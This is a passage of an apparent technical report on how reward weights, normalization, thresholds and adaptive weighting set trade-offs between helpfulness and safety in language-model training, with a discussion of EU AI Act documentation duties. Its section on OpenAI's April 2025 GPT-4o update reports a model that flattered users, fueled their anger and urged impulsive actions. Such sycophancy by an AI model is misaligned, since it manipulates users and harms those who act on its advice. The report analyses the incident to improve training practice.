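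The formula also limits compensation, because an answer's advantage can't exceed its lowest score plus ln(M)/k. With two criteria and k at 2, the limit is 0.35 above the lowest score, so the lopsided answer can't rise above −0.65, however clear it is. With 17 criteria and the same k, the limit is 1.42 above the lowest score, and an answer that scores −1 on one criterion can still get a positive advantage if it does well on the rest. A developer who adds criteria without raising k therefore weakens the protection each one gets.

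RVPO had higher average scores than GDPO at every model size. The 14B result is the most convincing because the researchers had chosen k at 7B, using HealthBench. They raised k from 0.5 to 2 during training. In single runs at 7B, this schedule ended at 0.204, but a run that started k at 1 instead of 0.5 ended at 0.000. On a tool-calling task with two rewards, RVPO learned the required format faster than GDPO but ended with about the same accuracy.

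The soft minimum gives the most weight to whichever standardized score is lowest, even if that criterion is optional. Weights applied after standardization don't reliably fix this. If an essential criterion has a weight of 1 and an optional one 0.3, an answer that scores +1 on both has weighted scores of 1 and 0.3. The optional criterion now has the lower score, and with k at 2, a small improvement in it counts about 1.2 times as much as the same improvement in the essential one. This may be why post-standardization weights lowered RVPO's final score from 0.204 to 0.078 in a single run.

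A faulty criterion can also gain influence. Making the judge's verdicts on one criterion completely random raised that criterion's weight to 2.1 times an equal share under a strict minimum and 1.2 times under the soft minimum. The change had no detected effect on HealthBench scores.

### Replacing the weight with a threshold

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2024) treats safety as a constraint. Training maximizes helpfulness while keeping harm below a threshold. The developer sets the threshold, and training finds the weight on harm needed to meet it.

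A threshold needs a score with a meaningful zero, which an ordinary reward model lacks. Dai and colleagues therefore asked annotators to compare answers for harmlessness and to label each one safe or unsafe. They trained a cost model on both kinds of data, so that unsafe answers receive positive costs and safe ones negative costs. In the first round, the cost model classified 95.6% of test answers correctly, compared with 55.4% for a model trained on the comparisons alone.

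Training subtracts λ times the cost from the helpfulness reward. The multiplier λ is the exchange rate between the two, and it changes during training according to

ln λ ← ln λ + α · λ · (average cost − threshold)

where α controls the speed of adjustment. Take a threshold of −3 and an α of 0.04, as in the second and third rounds. If the average cost is −1 and λ is 1, then ln λ rises by 0.08 and λ becomes 1.08. If the average cost is −5, λ falls to 0.92. The model therefore gets more pressure towards safety while it misses the threshold and less once it has met it.

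Rescaling the helpfulness reward no longer changes the priority. If the developer doubles the reward, λ must also double to meet the same threshold, so the trade-off stays the same. The scale of the cost still matters unless the threshold is zero. If every cost doubles, a threshold of −3 is only as strict as −1.5 was before.

The developer also has to compare the threshold with unstandardized costs. Costs standardized within each group always average zero, however harmful the answers are.

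In the original formulation, every answer had to have a cost of zero or less. Dai and colleagues couldn't guarantee this with reinforcement learning, so they constrained the average cost instead. Nine answers with costs of −2 and one with a cost of +15 have an average of −0.3, which satisfies a threshold of zero despite the very harmful answer. A stricter threshold leaves less room for such answers, but choosing one requires knowing roughly what the units mean. The cost model was trained partly as a classifier, so a cost of −3 corresponds to roughly a 5% probability that annotators would call the answer unsafe.

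If the model can't reach the threshold, λ keeps growing and helpfulness soon hardly affects training. In the example, if the average cost stayed at −1, λ would exceed 8 after twelve updates and keep growing ever faster.

Over three rounds of training, the share of harmful answers on the researchers' test prompts fell from 53.1% to 2.5%, according to human labels. Helpfulness also improved. Each round used new data, and the later rounds added prompts written to provoke harmful answers, so the constraint alone doesn't explain these improvements.

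A more direct test compared the method with seven fixed weights on cost, from 0.01 to 100. Weights of 0.5 or less and of 5 or more improved one objective at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 gave better compromises, but the adaptive multiplier still improved both helpfulness and harmlessness more. The researchers didn't test any weights between 2 and 5, so a fixed weight in that range might have done as well.

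### Weights that adapt during training

Safe RLHF adjusts its multiplier to meet a stated target. Other methods adjust the weights according to how training is going, without such a target. Lu and colleagues proposed two. The first keeps the ratios between the developer's declared weights and multiplies the total reward by a factor of 0.5 to 2, which is larger when the latest version of the model extends the Pareto front. With standard GRPO, however, the factor cancels because it is the same for every answer in a group. The improvements they found with GRPO, such as an increase in accuracy from 0.832 to 0.850, are therefore probably run-to-run variation.

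Their second method uses no preferences from the developer. It starts with equal weights and raises the weight of any objective whose gradient is large and points in the same direction as the others. When they trained a model to be accurate, concise and clear, the weight on conciseness fell from a third to about a fifth, and most of the difference went to accuracy.

The method still has a built-in priority. Its derivation starts from the goal of increasing the unweighted sum of all the objectives as much as possible at each step, so one point of accuracy is worth one point of conciseness. The weights change only to increase that sum. The final weights therefore don't measure how important accuracy is, although a developer might read them that way.

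With GRPO, the second method averaged 0.836 accuracy, 650 tokens and 0.980 clarity. The fixed weights in the same comparison gave similar accuracy but answers at least 180 tokens longer. In the paper's other experiment, which used a constant learning rate, one set of fixed weights reached 0.837 accuracy, 650 tokens and 0.970 clarity. Much of the second method's advantage may therefore have come from the learning-rate schedule.

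*SAW* (He, Bi and colleagues, 2026) uses a signal that takes less compute, the coefficient of variation, which is a reward's standard deviation divided by its mean. It weights each objective in proportion to this number, measured over the current batch. For a yes-or-no reward, the number is 1 when half the answers pass and 0.1 when 99% do, so an objective loses weight as the model masters it. This is similar to the saturation discount in SA-MRPO and has the same drawback for safety.

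Developers can combine SAW with declared weights by multiplying the two. He and colleagues point out that they don't interfere, because a declared weight doesn't affect the coefficient of variation. But the effective weight is still the product. If a developer declares weights of 3 for safety and 1 for helpfulness, and the coefficients are 0.1 and 0.5, the products are 0.3 and 0.5. Helpfulness then has the larger multiplier, even though safety's declared weight is three times as large.

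SAW's weights also depend on an arbitrary zero point. The coefficient requires a positive mean, so He and colleagues first subtract the lowest possible value from any reward that can be negative. A correctness reward with a mean of 2, a standard deviation of 1 and a minimum of −3 has a coefficient of 0.2. If the developer set the minimum at −10, the coefficient would be 0.08, even if no answer ever scored that low. He and colleagues acknowledge this dependence, although it didn't change the order of the coefficients in their experiments.

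The gains from SAW were small. On tool calling with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, it raised accuracy from 32.6% to 33.5% with GRPO and from 33.8% to 34.0% with GDPO. The researchers repeated the evaluations four times but reported no repeated training runs. SAW's clearest advantage is that it added less than 3% to training time, while the gradient-based method of Lu and colleagues added 159% to 189%.

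### What the developer has to state

| Form | What the developer states | How behavior responded |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on a standardized reward | The relative value of one standard deviation of each reward | Halving the length weight had almost no effect |
| Conditioned reward | Which objective comes first, and what counts as success on it | A large first effect, then gradual changes with GRPO but not with GDPO |
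| Soft minimum | How much a strength may offset a weakness | Higher average scores, but large swings between settings of k |
| Threshold | An acceptable average level of harm | Larger gains on both objectives than with fixed weights of 1 or 2 |
| Adaptive weights | A rule for changing the weights | Small or uncertain gains, and weights that drift from the declared ones |

Choosing a weight for a standardized reward is hard because a developer has to know how much real improvement one standard deviation represents, much as a swing weight depends on a specific range of improvement. The sweep by Liu and colleagues shows that even a well-chosen weight may not change behavior proportionally, so a developer who wants a particular share of short answers would have to train at several weights and measure the results.

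A threshold lets the developer state the desired result directly, and training can correct the multiplier when the model misses it. It suits objectives where some level is good enough. If every further reduction in harm is worth losing some helpfulness, a threshold is the wrong form, because it doesn't reward the model for doing better than required. A conditioned reward suits objectives that have little value on their own, such as brevity, which matters little if the answer is wrong.

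Both forms still leave a trade-off that depends on weights. With the conditioned length reward, the developer has to decide how much to reward brevity among correct answers. With a safety threshold, the cost model combines 14 categories of harm, including privacy violations, hate speech and self-harm, into one number. The cost model's training data determine how much each category counts, and the threshold applies only to the total.

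## When the choice should be made explicit

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update that made GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began restoring the previous version three days later. The update had changed the default personality of ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

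OpenAI's longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), attributes the failure partly to rewards. OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, for example whether answers are correct, helpful, safe and popular with users. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users, changed how the model used memory, and included fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they "weakened the influence of our primary reward signal", which had been holding sycophancy in check.

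OpenAI's standard test sets generally gave good results before the launch, and the few users who tried the new version seemed to like it. But the user trial's measures included thumbs-up ratings, so it partly tested the model on the same kind of signal that the update had added to training. Some expert testers said the model's behavior felt slightly off. None of the pre-launch evaluations specifically tracked sycophancy, and OpenAI went ahead because the trial users had reacted well. OpenAI later called this the wrong decision.

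### Was reward scaling the cause?

OpenAI's account doesn't establish that scaling caused the failure. It includes no weights, standard deviations or normalization steps, and OpenAI calls the explanation an early assessment. A primary signal can also lose influence without any rescaling. Suppose the primary reward scores a frank answer 1 point above a flattering one, and the thumbs reward scores the flattering answer 0.5 points higher. The frank answer wins by 0.5. If a normalization step triples the spread of the thumbs reward, the flattering answer wins by 0.5. But adding a second new signal that scores the flattering answer 0.6 points higher would also reverse the original result, with every scale unchanged.

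The thumbs data may also have been a poor reward at any scale. *GPT-4o sycophancy post mortem*, a collection of outside reactions, quotes Ryan Lowe, formerly of OpenAI, who considers it risky to include thumbs-up data at all. To separate these explanations, OpenAI could retrain the model with each change removed in turn, and then with the thumbs reward kept at half its weight. OpenAI does not report any such runs in its account.

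### The exchange rate as a standard of proof

Philosophers of science have long argued about whether technical choices like these are value judgments. *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (Rudner, 1953) gave the classic argument that they can be, now called the argument from inductive risk. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it should be depends on how bad a mistake would be. For example, a claim that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxin needs stronger evidence than a claim that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

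Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, extended the argument to earlier stages of research, including the choice of methods and the description of data. Her examples come from studies of dioxin, a toxic pollutant. A researcher classifying borderline tissue samples can lean towards false alarms or missed cancers, and the two kinds of error harm different people.

An exchange rate between rewards sets a standard of proof in a similar way. Suppose a detailed answer to a medical question is 2 points more helpful than a cautious one, but has a probability q of being unsafe, which would lose it one safety point. If a safety point is worth R helpfulness points, the detailed answer has the higher expected reward whenever q is below 2/R. With R at 10, training favors the detailed answer up to a 20% risk, and with R at 50, only up to 4%. In the earlier example of moving statistics,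 R rose from 10 to 50 because the model had become safer. In the raw sum, where R is 1, training would favor the detailed answer even if it was certain to be unsafe.

Henschen, in *How strong is the argument from inductive risk?*, argues that defenders of that argument have failed to answer two objections. Richard Jeffrey objected that a scientist's job is to assign probabilities to hypotheses, not to accept or reject them. Isaac Levi objected that deciding how to act presupposes value judgments, but deciding what to believe doesn't.

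These objections have less force against a training run than against science. A reward model could be designed as Jeffrey advises, so that it outputs only a probability, such as a 20% chance that an answer is unsafe. But the training algorithm must then make the answer more likely, less likely or neither, and that is a decision about how to act. The objections do support keeping the probability estimate separate from that decision, so that different people can check the probability and challenge the exchange rate.

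Engineers may set that rate without having any view about safety. *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* (2019) argues that people have to recognize that values are involved before they can choose them intentionally, though it concerns the field's choice of methods more than the settings of a training run.

### Judging the behavior instead

The opposing view is that reward scales are tuning parameters, like the learning rate and the batch size. A training run has many such parameters, nearly all of them affect behavior somewhat, and nobody expects developers to justify them morally. If two models behave identically, it hardly matters whether their training used weights of 3 to 1 or equal weights, so developers should test the finished model and adjust whatever settings improve it.

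Published weights can also mislead, because they don't determine behavior. In the math experiments with GDPO, halving the weight on length barely changed how often answers were too long. A reader who sees a weight of 3 for safety may conclude that the model is cautious, even if a normalization step has cancelled the weight.

*Misaligned by Design* (2025) describes a subtler problem, using the example of a program that looks for pneumonia in X-rays. If a missed case is ten times as bad as a false alarm, an engineer may give missed cases ten times the weight in the loss. But the program has to learn to tell the images apart as well as choose a classification based on what it has learned. Weights that encourage the right choices can weaken the learning, so the practice can backfire. The alternative is to train for accurate probabilities and apply the ten-to-one ratio afterwards, which still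 requires the engineer to state the ratio. A chatbot offers fewer opportunities to apply such a ratio after training, because its training has to determine how it writes answers as well as how it rates them.

Testing the finished model doesn't remove the value judgment, even though the tuning view is right that behavior is what matters in the end. When one candidate model is more helpful and another is safer, the developer has to decide how much helpfulness to give up for safety. Tests also detect only what somebody thought to test. OpenAI judged the April update by its behavior but had no measure of sycophancy. Publishing the reward weights would not have provided that measure, but knowing that a new signal had weakened the primary one could have prompted someone to ask what the primary signal had been preventing.

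### Signs that a default hides a decision

Developers can't justify every number in a training run, so the reward scale is worth choosing explicitly mainly when the objectives conflict and another reasonable normalization would produce a different model.

To check for conflict, the developer can sample pairs of answers and count how often two rewards rank them differently. Tsoi and Dönmez found that helpfulness and correctness rarely conflicted, but helpfulness and concision often did. Conflicts may be concentrated in prompts about medicines or self-harm, so a low average rate doesn't prove that the scale is harmless, and it makes sense to count those prompts separately.

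The developer can also estimate the effect of another normalization with little compute by reusing answers the model has already written. The developer computes each answer's advantage under several rules, such as the raw sum, frozen statistics and separate normalization within each group, and counts how often the sign changes. In the group of four answers used to introduce the two orders of normalization, switching from one order to the other reverses the sign for two of them. If the sign often changes, short training runs under each rule can show whether behavior changes too.

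The case for an explicit choice is stronger when the harm falls on people who had no say in it. Thumbs-up ratings record the immediate reactions of users who choose to click. A user may approve of an answer that encourages an impulsive decision and regret the decision a month later, and the user's family never gets to rate the answer. OpenAI says one of its biggest lessons was how many people had started using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. Similarly, a privately trained classifier misjudged the faces of people with darker skin more often, and those people did not choose its clipping threshold.

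A scale that is an accident of the data also needs attention, because it doesn't reflect an earlier judgment about how much the objective matters. Developers can recognize such a scale by asking whether it would change if they hired different annotators, collected a larger dataset or began with a safer model, even if nobody's opinion about the objectives changed. Reward-model scores, dataset sizes used as sampling rates and standard deviations measured on a starting model would all change, but a penalty that a team set after discussing how much harm it would accept would stay the same.

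### When a default is good enough

If the objectives rarely conflict, even on high-stakes prompts, and several normalizations produce about the same behavior, there is no trade-off worth documenting, and the team could reasonably keep equal weights.

A default is also acceptable when mistakes are easy to see, do little harm and are easy to reverse. One group of models trained to call software tools never learned the required format, and a single test revealed the failure. The developer can change the setting and train again before anyone uses the model. Sycophancy was harder to notice, and it affected people who were already using the product.

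Researchers comparing algorithms on a benchmark can usually keep a default too, because the benchmark's score already defines how much each part counts. That reason no longer applies if someone later builds a product with the same settings. Even for a finished product, the developer should repeat the check after adding a reward or changing the training data.

### What a developer could write down

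Developers can state the choice most directly as an exchange rate in the objectives' original units, for example "an unsafe answer must be at least ten points more helpful to score as well as a safe one." People can disagree with that rate without knowing anything about standard deviations. The collisions per kilometre that Knox and colleagues calculated for self-driving cars serve the same purpose. If the rate varies between prompts, as it does under separate normalization, developers can give a typical value and a range.

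A statement like this describes what training rewards, but the model may not follow it closely. The developer can check this with a sensitivity sweep, which means training at half, one and two times the chosen weight and reporting the resulting behavior, such as the share of unsafe answers and the average helpfulness. Readers can then see whether changing the weight changes the behavior, which answers the objection that published weights mislead. The sweep takes three training runs instead of one. Running it on a smaller model takes less compute, though that model may respond differently from the full-sized one.

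A record of the normalization steps costs almost nothing. This is what it might contain for the report's first example, with a helpfulness score of up to 10 and a safety score of 0 or 1:

| Entry | Example | What follows from it |
|---|---|---|
| Declared weights | 1 and 1 | Nothing without the other entries |
| Order | Standardize each reward, then add | The weights apply to standard deviations, not points |
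| Statistics | Standard deviations of 5 and 0.5, frozen before training | A safety point is worth ten helpfulness points |
| Clipping | Standardized rewards cut at ±5 | No effect on a safety score with this spread |
| Prompts | 10% written to provoke unsafe answers | Safety rarely varies in the other 90%, so helpfulness decides most updates |

Outsiders with this record could recalculate the exchange rate, and the developer's own staff could compare it with the record for the previous version.

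Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues (2022) proposed a broader document of this kind in *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning*. A Reward Report describes what a system optimizes for and the assumptions behind that choice, and the developer keeps it up to date after release. Lambert explains in *Deep RL Course documentation* that the report's change log combines designers' records of changes to training parameters or data with users' reports of changes they notice, such as harmful behavior. The report also lists what should trigger an update.

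For GPT-4o, the designers would have logged the new thumbs reward and users would have logged the flattery, and having both in one log would have made the connection easier to spot. A trigger such as "any new reward signal" would also have forced a review before the launch. But the proposal depends on companies cooperating, because outsiders who record how a chatbot behaves can't supply its reward scales. Lambert notes that private companies keep many important systems closed, which leaves the public to document them.

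### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act requires developers to document what a model optimizes for. For general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, *Annex XI* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires a description of the key design choices in training, the reasons for them, "what the model is designed to optimise for" and the relevance of the different parameters. For high-risk systems, *Annex IV* (European Commission) has similar wording and adds decisions about trade-offs, but only those in the technical solutions adopted to meet the Act's requirements for such systems. A choice between helpfulness and brevity would therefore often fall outside this trade-off requirement.

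Neither annex mentions reward weights or normalization. A regulator could read "the relevance of the different parameters" as including them, but a developer could argue that a list of objectives is enough.

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which developers can sign to help show compliance, contains a form for this documentation. The recommended length is 400 words for the training process, including what the model optimizes for, and 200 words for how and why the developer made key design choices. The form's sample answer includes the Adam optimizer and a statement that training on human preferences aligns the model "with human values". A developer could give an equally general answer without disclosing which values take priority over others.

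These two fields are for national authorities and the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises general-purpose models. Both receive the information only on request and must keep it confidential. The code merely encourages developers to consider publishing it.

A separate chapter of the code, reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, applies to models with systemic risk, broadly the most capable ones. Their developers must tell the AI Office how they intend the model to prioritize different principles and instructions. Chan (2026), in *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, argues that this requirement probably covers only conflicts that could significantly affect systemic risk, because documenting every conflict would be an extreme burden. OpenAI's published specification has more than 30 principles, and even 30 principles form 435 pairs.

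A statement of intended priorities is a useful standard for judging behavior, but it doesn't show whether training follows those priorities. For example, OpenAI's specification already discouraged sycophancy when the company released the April update.

The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2, 2025. Models already on the EU market by then have until August 2, 2027 to comply, according to Mishcon de Reya's *GPAI model guidance and training data templates published by Commission* (2025). Enforcement began on August 2, 2026. Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026) reports that the Commission can evaluate models, restrict access to them and impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. Three weeks after enforcement began, the AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information, which Mätzler describes in *Takeaways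 for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

The EU amended the Act in 2026, which delayed the rules for high-risk systems. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, gives start dates of December 2, 2027 for high-risk uses that the Act lists separately and August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products. According to the timeline, the Commission had not yet requested technical standards for general-purpose models, so no such standard specifies how much detail about optimization is enough.

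### What developers publish

OpenAI's account of the sycophantic update is unusually frank about a training failure. In it, OpenAI acknowledges that the relative weighting of reward signals shapes a model's behavior, but omits the weights, the normalization steps, and the number of signals. OpenAI did not promise to publish reward weights, though it did promise to treat problems such as deception and poor reliability as reasons to block a launch, and to explain known limitations when it announces incremental updates.

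Research papers can be more specific. Meta's Llama 2 paper and Alibaba's paper on the medical chatbot both describe normalization steps as well as settings. Apple's researchers also reported that their rubric weights had cancelled out, a mistake that readers could not have found from the declared weights alone.

Companies have some reason to keep complete reward recipes private, since competitors could copy them. That reason is weaker for an exchange rate between objectives, which describes a priority without revealing the reward models or the data. OpenAI could have published how much user approval had to rise to offset a given drop in its primary signal, both before and after the April update.
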